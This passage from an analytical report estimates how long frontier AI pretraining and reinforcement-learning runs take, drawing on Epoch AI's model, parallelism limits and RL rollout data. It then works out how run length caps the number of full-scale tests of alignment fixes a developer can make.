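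The loss data don't support the conclusion that most of the known frontier runs were far too long. That conclusion would follow if hardware and algorithms were now improving seven times as fast as Epoch assumed, because the best run length would then be 8.6 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 1.2 months, or about five weeks.

The biggest problem is that loss also falls when a developer uses more computation. OpenAI's chart has no figures for training FLOP, which Raschka says he would like to see. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the jump matches what outsiders already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. In gw's account, once the company had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all that research at once and use the extra chips it had gathered.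 gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it is the leading explanation.

The difference between a catch-up and a lasting speed-up is crucial for run length because the model depends on how much a developer will gain by waiting. If OpenAI used up two years of saved research in early 2026, waiting another year would not bring the same gain again, and the best run length might hardly have changed.

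The slow period before 2026 is also a poor baseline. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), there was little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Algorithms may still have improved in that time, because a developer that reaches the same loss with a third of the computation has made a threefold algorithmic improvement without lowering its loss.

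Loss also doesn't capture improvements in RL. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens this way. Among open reasoning models with equally good base models, capability scores rose about half as fast (interval 35% to 75%) as for the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

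Progress in RL is a reason to delay a long RL run, but not always a reason to delay pretraining, because a developer can apply a new RL method to a base model it already has. The best run length could therefore differ between the two stages, and a single rate for all algorithmic progress would be slightly wrong for both.

Some doubts concern the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. This 2024 change could distort the earlier slope but would not by itself produce a break in 2026. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact, though the blog expresses doubt about this.

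Estimating algorithmic progress from loss requires knowing how much computation each model used and estimating what older methods would have achieved with it. Suppose a new model used 5 times as much computation as the last one, and the developer knows from smaller experiments that the old recipe would have needed 20 times as much to reach the same loss. Better algorithms then account for a factor of 4. If the two training runs started a year apart, algorithms improved by a factor of 4 in a year, and the best length for a run is about 7 months. Someone who knew only that the loss had fallen could not tell this case from one in which the developer kept the old recipe and used 20 times as much computation.

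Expectations about future progress also affect how long a run is worth doing. Pachocki's post suggested that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. A developer that took this seriously would be reluctant to begin a nine-month pretraining run in early 2027, regardless of how the loss curve had changed in 2026.

### What a shorter run costs

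Given how uncertain the best length is, it helps that missing it by a moderate amount costs little. Suppose a run lasts x times the best length, so that T − S = x/g. Putting this into the formula for F(S) and dividing by the maximum gives

share of the maximum = x × e^(1 − x).

This calculation is original to this report, not one of Epoch AI's results. It applies to the versions of the model with a single combined growth rate, including the 2025 update. The table uses the best length from that update, 8.6 months.

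| Run length | Share of the best length | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum | Extra budget needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | One quarter | 53% | 89% |
| 4.3 months | Half | 82% | 21% |
| 6.4 months | Three quarters | 96% | 4% |
| 8.6 months | All | 100% | None |
| 12.9 months | One and a half times | 91% | 10% |
| 17.2 months | Twice | 74% | 36% |

A developer could halve its longest sensible run and lose less than a fifth of its effective compute. It could make up the loss by spending about 21% more on chips, provided the larger cluster was as efficient. This is fairly good news for alignment because, under the model, a developer has no strong reason to insist on an eight-month run if a four-month one would let it correct mistakes sooner.

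At the same rates, an 80-day run like that of Llama 3.1 gets about 61% of the maximum effective compute, and a one-month run gets about 28%. For short runs, effective compute is almost proportional to run length, because starting a few weeks later gives a run only slightly better chips and methods.

Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree, and the calculation also shows how much a developer loses by planning around the wrong one. Suppose a developer plans for 8.6 months, but algorithms are improving by a factor of 6 each year, so the best length is 5.7 months. Its run is then 1.5 times too long, and it loses only about 9%. If the factor is instead 1.57 and the best length is 16 months, the same run is about half as long as it should be, and the developer loses about 15%.

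### Whether developers choose run length this way

During a 2023 mentorship program, a student working with Epoch AI's researchers tested the original model on real training runs. Only 95 of the 746 runs in a merged dataset had enough information to use, and most of the others had no recorded length. The longest took 4,320 hours, or six months, in 2019.

Updated with the then-current estimate of algorithmic progress, the model's four limits were 42.6, 10.0, 9.1 and 5.4 months. The six-month run exceeded the shortest limit, which assumed that hardware, budgets and algorithms all improved and that nobody could add chips midway. All 95 runs fit within the other three. This is weak support for the model, because many other theories would also predict that nobody trains a model for more than nine months.

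The student then checked whether developers were making the trade-off in the model. If they were waiting for better hardware, they should have been using recent chips. The average run used a type of chip that had come out 2.5 years earlier, and so got only about half the price-performance available. Within a given year, runs that started later, on better chips, should also have been shorter. The data showed no such relationship except in 2016, which had only four runs.

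Another test found a strong correlation between run length and computation per dollar, even among runs longer than 100 hours and among those above 10²⁰ FLOP. The correlation should have been weak if developers were already near the best length, because they would gain little by training longer. The result is less damaging than it seems, because computation per dollar is run length multiplied by price-performance, and the lengths in the data varied by several orders of magnitude. That made a strong correlation almost unavoidable. It mainly shows that most runs were well below the limit, where more time still helps a great deal.

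Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, gave the student more direct evidence. They said that researchers generally don't try to get the most computation per dollar and don't think much about delaying a run for better hardware, since large jumps between chip generations make progress hard to predict. They also said that developers sometimes switch to new methods partway through training, and that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's run by changing its hardware midway. The student was more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that it would not in future.

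The evidence is limited because few of the 95 runs were at the frontier, and the cutoff of 10²⁰ FLOP is only a millionth of 10²⁶. A small research group using whatever chips it has may not behave like a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. But the data contain no evidence that frontier developers were following the rule either.

Sevilla later replied that the argument still gives a convincing upper limit. He thinks that in practice developers mostly weigh how much a model is improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. That would make them stop before the upper limit, which doesn't account for the benefit of finishing sooner. He expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

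This reply seems right about the upper limit, but it makes the model much less useful for predicting typical run lengths. A developer whose competitor is about to release something may stop training after three months, even if nine would have given it more computation per dollar.

### Deadlines, uneven progress and rented chips

Real developers rarely have a fixed deadline, and many would accept a later finish for a better model. Sevilla and colleagues answer that many developers start runs at different times. Among the models released in any quarter, the one trained with the most computation will tend to have had the run closest to the best length, even if no developer planned it that way. This argument works if developers have similar budgets, but a company with several times as much money can use the most computation even if its run is badly timed.

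Hardware doesn't improve smoothly either. New generations of chips come out every year or two, so delaying a four-month run by a few weeks usually doesn't change which chips are available. This objection matters a lot for the 3.6-year limit, which depends entirely on hardware, but much less for the newer versions. Even if hardware gave no reason to wait, algorithmic progress of 3× a year would still imply a limit of 1 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.91 years, or 10.9 months.

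Uncertainty makes shorter runs more attractive. A developer that commits its chips for nine months can't easily respond if someone finds a better method in the third month. Sevilla and colleagues compare this to investing, where people who are unsure about the future avoid tying up their money for long. Failures also favor shorter runs, since a serious bug can force a developer to throw away a half-finished run. For both reasons, they think their limits are probably too high.

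The assumption about buying chips has the largest effect. In the model, a developer that buys chips three months before the deadline gets only three months of work from them. In reality, the developer can then use the chips for the next training run or to answer users' requests, or rent them out. Buying late is therefore much less wasteful than in the model, which again favors shorter runs.

The model does not work at all for a developer that rents its chips. A developer that needs only a small part of a cloud company's capacity pays for the hours it uses, so renting 1,000 chips for 100 days costs about the same as renting 100,000 for one day. It would do best to wait until just before the deadline, when chips and methods are at their best, and then train on as many chips as it can get. If it could rent any number of chips, and they could all train the same AI system without slowing each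 other down, the best run length would be close to zero.

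## What keeps a run from being made shorter

Chips that train the same model slow each other down because they have to exchange data constantly and wait for one another's results. Each chip a developer adds shortens the run by less than the one before, and eventually adding more stops helping. This happens for different reasons in pretraining and in RL.

### Why pretraining can't be divided without limit

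Pretraining is a long series of updates to the weights. For each update, the chips process a batch of text, work out how each weight should change, combine their results and apply the change. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so it can't begin until the previous one is finished.

Suppose a developer trains on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 20 million. That takes a million updates, which at 5 seconds each last 58 days. To finish sooner, the developer has to make each update faster or use fewer of them.

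A faster update means dividing the same work among more chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, describe four ways to do this. Each chip can take some of the batch's text, a slice of every large matrix of weights, or some of the model's layers. In sparse models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use a few of them for each token, each chip can also hold some of the experts. The largest runs do best with a mixture of these methods. But every method requires chips to send each other results, and each chip's share of the work shrinks as the cluster grows.

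Small shares are inefficient because a chip computes much faster than it can fetch data. In the time an H100 takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, it can do about 300 multiplications and additions. To stay busy, it has to use each number it fetches many times, which happens only when it multiplies large matrices. If the matrices are square and smaller than about 900 numbers on a side, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory. Data moves between chips even more slowly than between a chip and its memory.

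Every operation also has a minimum duration, however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100 and allow about as much again for the network. A model's layers have to run in order, first forwards to make the predictions and then backwards to work out the changes. With 100 layers and two multiplications per layer in each direction, an update takes at least

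4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds,

no matter how many chips the developer has. At that speed, a million updates would take an hour, so this minimum is nowhere near the 58 days in the example.

Getting by with fewer updates means using larger batches. More text gives a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change, so the developer can safely take a bigger step. Beyond a certain batch size the estimate is already good enough and more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

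progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + n/b)

Here b is the batch size and n is the critical batch size, the point around which returns start to diminish quickly. If the batch is a tenth of n, doubling it cuts the number of updates by 45%. If the batch equals n, doubling it cuts the number by only 25%, and the run has to process half as much text again in total. At four times n, doubling saves 10%. (These percentages are calculated here from the formula.)

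The critical batch size rises as a model improves, so better models can use more chips. How fast it rises is uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of training computation, so a run with ten times the computation could use batches about 1.5 times as large. DeepSeek's researchers found growth closer to the cube root, which gives a factor of 2.1.

### How short a pretraining run could be

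Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to see where these limits start to matter. For a given amount of training computation, it estimates a sensible model size and batch size and searches for the best way to divide the work. It then finds the smallest cluster that can finish within a fixed time, usually three months.

In simulated H100 clusters, utilization (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve) fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once runs exceeded about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for sparse models. Past about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could complete a run in three months, because the minimum durations alone added up to more than that.

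Known training runs are well below both thresholds. Grok 4, the largest with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the first threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a two-hundredth of that threshold. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years, which now looks too early.

Better hardware would raise the limits somewhat. If a developer could join all its H100s with the fast links that normally connect only eight of them, the first threshold would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cutting every delay to a tenth as well would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. Larger batches could help more. With the growth in batch size that DeepSeek found, the threshold would be about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, because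 fewer operations would have to run one after another.

The study asks how large a run can get in three months, whereas a developer that wants quick tests of an alignment fix needs to know how short a run of a given size can get. The same equations give a rough answer. If the hardware, batch size and number of layers stay the same, twice the time allows a model twice as large to train on twice as much text, which takes four times the computation. The largest possible run therefore grows with the square of its length, and

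shortest length = 3 months × √(computation ÷ three-month limit).

The next table applies this to the two limits for H100s. The last column assumes 40% of peak speed. All the figures are this report's own calculations, not the study's.

| Training computation | Shortest efficient run | Shortest possible run | H100s needed for the efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.5 days | 5 hours | 450,000 |
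| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 14 days | 11 hours | 1 million |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3 months | 3 days | 6.4 million |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so by this estimate a developer with enough chips could finish it in less than a quarter of that time without wasting many of them. The number of chips available is a tighter limit than the physics of moving data, at least for models of this size.

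The 6.5-day estimate is very rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their simplified formulas could be off by a factor of 10 or even 100 for the first threshold. A tenfold error in computation changes the run length by a factor of about 3, so the true figure could be 2 days or 20. Their baseline also assumes about 20 tokens of training text per weight. Developers now often train smaller models on far more text, which takes more updates and leaves less work to divide within each one.

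Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) shows that efficiency can fall long before the simulated threshold. It describes a reasoning model comparable to mid-sized models from the leading developers. The base model is sparse and uses 35 billion of its trillion weights for each token. During development, the team doubled its cluster from 4,096 to 8,192 chips and switched to more and smaller experts. Utilization dropped from 22% to about 16% because, with smaller multiplications, fixed delays took up a larger share of the time. Engineering work brought it back up to 20%.

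The team also chose its design partly to save calendar time. The final layout alternates sparse expert layers with ordinary ones. The team compared it with a layout that had experts in every layer. That alternative needed only about 6% more computation to reach the same quality but would have taken about 37% longer. A developer can therefore shorten a run somewhat through the model's design as well as through the size of its cluster.

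### Breakdowns and construction

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulate chips that never fail, but in a real pretraining run one chip failure can stop the whole job. The chips then have to restart from the last checkpoint and repeat whatever they had done since.

Adding chips does not reduce the time lost to chip failures. If every chip has the same chance of failing on a given day, twice as many chips running for half as long will have the same number of failures, and each failure will still stop the entire job for about as long as before.

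Microsoft AI lost a total of 51 hours of its pretraining run to overhead and reports that the ideal duration was 90% of the actual one. That implies the run took about 510 hours, or three weeks, according to *MAI-1*, an online technical note about the company's models. Restarts and other periods without progress took 14 hours, and repeated work took another 6.5. If those 20.5 hours stayed constant while the rest of the run sped up in proportion to the number of chips, they would rise from 4% of the run to 8% with twice as many chips and 25% with eight times as many. Better hardware and quicker restarts can reduce the loss, so it is more an engineering problem than a fixed limit.

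Getting the extra chips takes much longer than any training run. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and that a data center for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. If chip factories become the constraint, building a new one takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds roughly a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. Some companies are faster, such as xAI, which built its Colossus cluster of more than 100,000 H100s in 122 days.

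A developer in a hurry can instead take chips from other work, since these delays limit only the total number of chips a company has. A company with at least 450,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a week by using 450,000 of them instead of 100,000, but it would have to interrupt a great deal of other work. That would be hard to justify just to test one alignment fix sooner.

### What happens in one step of RL

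RL also consists of updates in sequence, but the model has to produce the training data itself. Microsoft AI's process works roughly like this:

1. **Generate.** The model makes 16 attempts at a problem. If between 5% and 80% of them succeed, it makes 128 more. Otherwise the system drops the problem, because the model learns little from problems that it nearly always or almost never solves.
2. **Score.** A program checks each attempt, for example by running tests on the code. For tasks without a clear right answer, another AI model acts as the judge.
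3. **Update.** Training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.
4. **Repeat.** The chips that generate rollouts receive the new weights and continue.

The update depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same problem. Suppose 32 of 128 attempts fix a bug, with each success scored 1 and each failure 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then counts as (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ +1.7 in the update, and each failure as about −0.6.

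In the simplest version, each update waits for a complete set of fresh rollouts, so

time per step = slowest rollout + scoring + update.

More chips let the model work on more attempts at once, but they do little to speed up any single attempt, because the model writes each token after seeing the ones before it. If it uses software tools, it also has to wait for their results, and a ten-minute test suite takes just as long on a larger cluster.

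Long tasks therefore lengthen a training run. If each rollout takes 2 hours and each update waits for new rollouts from the latest model, 1,000 updates take at least 2,000 hours, or about 83 days.

Rollouts of that length are realistic. Lambert shows a Microsoft chart of how long a million rollouts took on one day of a production run. The next table gives the medians and how long 1,000 updates would take if each waited for a rollout of median length. A turn is one round of the model acting and receiving a result.

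| Type of task | Median rollout | Turns | 1,000 updates in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 | 1.4 days |
| Math and science | 7 minutes | 1 | 5 days |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 | 8 days |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 | 24 days |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 | 35 days |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 | 40 days |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 | 65 days |

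The last column is too optimistic because a batch takes as long as its slowest rollout, not a typical one. *Dockerless* (2026), a paper on checking coding agents' work without running it, recorded the times of 7,680 rollouts during RL. They most often took 40 to 50 minutes, but some ran until the time limit. Switching the scoring method changed the average by less than 150 seconds, so the slowest rollouts determined how long a step took.

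Even rare delays matter in a large group. If 1% of rollouts take more than three hours, a group of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one.

A developer can set a stricter time limit, but then the model gets less practice on the tasks that take longest, which are often the hardest. Microsoft AI used a similar limit temporarily, capping rollouts at about 8,000 tokens at first and then doubling the cap in stages to 128,000, to avoid spending time on very long attempts before the model could benefit from them.

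Safety measures can also add to the computation a run needs. According to Lambert, after a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. If a developer monitored every rollout this way without adding chips, an RL run that spends most of its time generating rollouts would take up to 20% longer.

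### Overlapping generation and training

Large developers can avoid most of the waiting with asynchronous RL, in which some chips generate rollouts continuously while others train on those that have already finished. A slow rollout goes into a later update instead of holding up the rest.

Generating rollouts takes more work than updating the weights, so it gets most of the chips. Microsoft AI's largest RL job used 4,864 chips, with 4,096 generating rollouts and 768 updating the weights.

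A long rollout is stale by the time it finishes, because the model has changed and might no longer make the same choices. Training corrects for this using the ratio of each token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that produced it. If the probability has risen from 10% to 20%, the ratio is 2. The correction becomes unreliable when ratios get too far from 1, so developers limit how much those tokens can influence an update.

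Developers also limit how far a rollout can fall behind the latest weights. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested a setup in which the generating chips receive new weights as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of a rollout. The training chips pause if they get too many updates ahead, and a limit of 8 worked best. This setup reached about the same final performance as an older asynchronous method but needed less computation, because the chips were idle less often. Microsoft AI discards rollouts only when they are more than 40 updates behind.

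Such a limit gives asynchronous runs a minimum length of their own. If a rollout has to finish before the model has moved on by k updates, then k updates must take at least as long as the rollout. For the whole run,

shortest length ≈ number of updates × rollout time ÷ k.

The table shows the result for 1,000 updates, assuming that the developer wants to keep rollouts up to the length shown and that a rollout's age is counted from when it starts.

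| Rollout time | Each update waits for fresh rollouts | Up to 8 updates behind | Up to 40 updates behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 21 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 hours | 83 days | 10 days | 2 days |
| 8 hours | 333 days | 42 days | 8 days |
| 24 hours | 1,000 days | 125 days | 25 days |

Asynchronous RL shortens the 83-day example to 2 to 10 days, provided the developer has enough chips to generate and train at that speed. This greatly weakens the argument that long tasks force RL runs to last for months, though less so for tasks that take a day. The table also covers only 1,000 updates, while large runs can have several thousand.

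Microsoft AI points out that staleness also affects the hardest problems most, because they tend to need the longest rollouts. The team reduced the size of its updates by a tenth at the longest lengths to keep training stable. A model generally needs more updates when they are smaller, so some of the time saved by overlapping is lost.

Instability can delay a run far more than that. Early in the project, small numerical differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that trained on them sometimes built up until the model's performance collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often didn't work, because the weights had already been damaged many updates earlier. The team instead took around a million successful rollouts from the failed run, trained an earlier version of the model to imitate them, and resumed RL from there. This method saved most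 of the progress and also let the team transfer the results of one RL run to a newer base model without starting again.

Dividing RL by subject can also save time. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models in parallel, one for science and math, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on examples from all three and finished with a short RL run. The total time is that of the slowest specialist plus the merging and final RL. Lambert describes this as the general direction of post-training in 2026 and lists DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's latest GPT models among those that merge specialists similarly.

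### How long RL runs take

Most published RL runs are from open models, and many reports give chip-hours instead of dates. Khatri and colleagues used their training recipe, ScaleRL, for their two largest runs, one on a model with 8 billion weights and the other on Llama 4 Scout, a larger sparse model from Meta. They also give figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and for ProRL, an experiment with a model of 1.5 billion weights. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that RL for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 chips. The later RL extension of Olmo 3 took 21 days on 224 chips.

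The last column of the table gives the time each run would take on 512 chips, assuming no loss of efficiency. This comparison is approximate because the chips were of different types.

| RL run | Updates | Chip-hours | Time on 512 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | About 2,000 | 16,000 | 1.3 days |
| ScaleRL, Llama 4 Scout | 7,100 | 50,000 | 4 days |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion weights | 7,400 | 100,000 | 8 days |
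| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | | 100,000 | 8 days |
| Olmo 3 extension | | 113,000 | 9 days |
| MiniMax-M1 | | 258,000 | 21 days |

None of these needed months on a cluster of moderate size, but they are a poor guide to the frontier in late 2026 because their tasks were short and their budgets small. If the 8-billion-weight ScaleRL run took 8 days, each update took about 95 seconds. That pace is possible with math problems and a limit of about 14,000 tokens per rollout. It would be impossible with software tasks that take 93 minutes each. Even if rollouts could be 40 updates behind, the updates would have to be at least 140 seconds apart.

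Frontier developers use much more computation for RL. A month on the 4,864 chips of Microsoft AI's largest RL job would use 3.5 million chip-hours, 35 times as many as the bigger ScaleRL run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased RL computation more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Some of these increases may have come from using more chips instead of training for longer.

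Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of the calendar time an RL run takes. Each update in *MAI-Thinking-1* used about 7,000 to 12,000 rollouts. If the million rollouts in the company's chart were a full day's output and all of them went into training, they would cover roughly 80 to 140 updates. At that pace, 3,000 updates would take three to five weeks, and 7,000 would take seven to twelve. Training would be faster if the chart shows only a sample of the day's rollouts, and slower if some rollouts were discarded. The chart may also come from a different run with different settings. The estimate makes an RL run of one to three months plausible for a large developer.

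A developer also has a lot of freedom over when to stop. Khatri and colleagues found that performance during RL follows an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computation used so far, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B describes how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for their best recipe. A run that uses four times C_mid gets 94% of the possible gain, and one that stops halfway, at twice C_mid, gets 80%. Halving an RL run of that length loses some of the gain, but a developer that only wants to know whether an alignment fix works might accept that.

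Developers have tended to use extra capacity to train better models, as they have in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches and longer rollouts each slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. These findings give a developer with more chips reason to keep its RL runs long.

The evidence therefore supports RL runs of up to about three weeks for open models. It also suggests that some runs at large developers last one to three months, though no published dates confirm this. Longer tasks could lengthen RL runs the most from here, and Lambert notes that some tasks now take hours or even days. If each rollout takes 24 hours and can fall at most 40 updates behind the current model, a run of 5,000 updates would take at least 125 days, and adding chips would not shorten it.

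## How run length becomes a number of tests

A developer that wants to learn from each full-scale test has to finish one before it designs the next. Suppose it has W months to get a fix right. Each attempt takes L months of training and o months of overhead, which covers finding the cause of the misbehavior, designing a fix and measuring how the new model behaves. The largest number of tests is

W ÷ (L + o), rounded down.

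This formula and the calculations from it below are original to this report. L covers all the training the developer has to repeat, which may be several runs in a row. If pretraining takes one month and RL takes two, L is three months for a fix that changes the pretraining data.

The table uses a 24-month window, about as long as *Putting up Bumpers* suggests developers may have. Developers don't publish their overhead, so the table covers three values.

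| Training time (L) | Tests with 2 months of overhead | Tests with 1 month | Tests with 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 months | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 month | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 1 week | 10 | 19 | 34 |

With two months of overhead, cutting the training time from nine months to three doubles the number of tests from two to four, and cutting it to one month doubles it again to eight. Even training that took no time would allow only 12 tests, because the overhead alone would fill the two years. Faster diagnosis adds no tests when training takes nine months, which is 82% of each cycle. When training takes one month, a third of the cycle, halving the overhead adds four tests.

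Rounding down also matters when runs are long. With two months of overhead, a developer gets two tests whether its training takes ten months or just over six.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run took 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Runs of that length would allow three or four tests in two years. Runs of 29 days, the earlier estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, would allow eight.

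AI may already be reducing the overhead. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its internal research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, though it did none of the work fully autonomously. Such help could speed up diagnosis and design, but it would do less for faults that are discovered only after many people have used a model for a while.

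Whether two tests are too few depends on how often fixes work. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 51% with two tests, 76% with four and 94% with eight. Real attempts aren't independent, because developers learn from failures, which should improve later attempts, but a fault that remains after two good ideas have been tried is probably one of the harder ones to fix.

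### How long a fault waits for a tested fix

Developers train new models anyway, so the cheapest way to test a fix at full scale is to include it in the next model. Suppose a developer trains its models back to back, with each run lasting L, and finds a fault at a random moment. On average it waits L/2 for the next run to start and L for that run to finish, or 1.5 × L in total. The total ranges from L to 2L, depending on when the developer finds the fault.

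Diagnosis, design and evaluation add the overhead on top. Time spent on diagnosis and design doesn't change the average wait for a starting date, because the fix will also be ready at a more or less random point in the training schedule. With two months of overhead, the average time from finding a fault to knowing whether the fix works is therefore

- 15.5 months if runs take nine months,
- 6.5 months if they take three, and
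- 3.5 months if they take one.

Overlapping the runs shortens the wait for the next one to start. If a developer always has three nine-month runs in progress, evenly spaced, a new one starts every three months. The average wait falls from 4.5 months to 1.5, but each run still takes nine months, so the total before overhead falls only from 13.5 months to 10.5.

With overlap, developers also start runs before they know how earlier ones turned out. In this example, the run that starts in month 0 finishes in month 9, and with two months of overhead the next fix is ready in month 11. The runs of months 3, 6 and 9 have already started by then, so the run of month 12 is the first that can use the result. Six runs finish within 24 months, but a chain in which each run builds on the previous run's result can include at most two of them, the same number as without overlap.

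Overlapping runs also have to share chips. A developer whose chips could finish one run in three months could instead split them among three simultaneous runs that take nine months each. Either way it finishes three runs every nine months, but if it does them one at a time, it learns the result of a fix three months after starting the run instead of nine. Splitting the chips makes sense mainly when a single run can't make good use of all of them, as with RL on very long tasks, or when some chips would otherwise sit idle while researchers study the last result.

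### Tests per unit of progress

If the danger comes from how capable AI is, a developer needs to run enough tests before its models become much more capable, whether that growth takes more or less than 24 months. A fixed 24-month window may therefore be the wrong period over which to count tests.

For runs of the best length, the answer is surprisingly simple. Sevilla and colleagues showed that the best length is 1/g when chips and methods together improve at a rate g. During one such run, the effective compute that a dollar buys therefore grows by a factor of

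e^(g × 1/g) = e ≈ 2.7,

whatever g is. A thousandfold increase takes ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 runs, or about seven. If progress doubles in speed, the best run length halves and the developer fits twice as many runs into a year, but it still gets about seven of them per thousandfold increase.

This is fairly discouraging for anyone who hopes that runs will get shorter on their own as progress speeds up. Each test would use a model made with 2.7 times as much effective compute per dollar as the last, and a fix that worked on one model might not work on the next.

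Developers get more tests if their runs are shorter than the best length. At Epoch AI's 2025 rates for hardware and algorithms, effective compute per dollar takes about 59 months to increase a thousandfold. That allows about 20 runs of three months, with an increase of only 42% from one to the next. As discussed in the earlier sections, runs of a few weeks to a few months are also more plausible for most current models than runs of eight or nine months.

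But the 1/g rule doesn't protect a developer that keeps its runs at three months. If algorithmic progress became twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the thousandfold increase would take about 33 months, and only 11 runs would fit instead of 20. Two months of overhead per test would lower both counts, leaving about 7 runs instead of about 12.

Growing budgets have a similar effect, since a developer that spends more on each model reaches a given level of effective compute sooner. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

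The next table gives the number of runs per thousandfold increase in effective compute, rounded to the nearest whole number and excluding overhead. The last two rows assume that the budget for each training run grows fourfold a year, the same rate as Anthropic's total spending.

| What is growing | Time for a thousandfold increase | Best run length | Runs of the best length | Runs of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
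| Hardware and algorithms, at 2025 rates | 59 months | 8.6 months | 7 | 20 |
| The same, with algorithms twice as fast | 33 months | 4.8 months | 7 | 11 |
| 2025 rates and budgets, no chips added during a run | 30 months | 4.3 months | 7 | 10 |
| 2025 rates and budgets, chips added during a run | 30 months | 6.2 months | 5 | 10 |

If a developer can't add chips during a run, the best run length shrinks to match the growing budget, and seven runs still fit. If it can add chips, the best run is longer and only about five fit. For a developer that keeps to three-month runs, fourfold budget growth halves the number of runs whether or not it can add chips.

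A fourfold rise is probably too high for individual runs. Total spending includes the cost of answering users' requests, and companies don't have to put extra money into larger runs. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while its spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

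Money that goes into experiments can still reduce the number of tests, because it speeds up algorithmic progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

With the same amount of labor, four times the R&D compute would make software progress about 1.9 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that, after accounting for this, AI's own work explains less than half of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. Which of them is right makes little difference to the number of tests, because acceleration from either compute or AI's own work leaves less time for testing between one capability level and the next.

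### Whether chips or time run out first

If chips were the main constraint, a developer could run more full-scale tests by buying chips or moving them from other work. But if calendar time is the constraint, more chips help only to the extent that they shorten each run.

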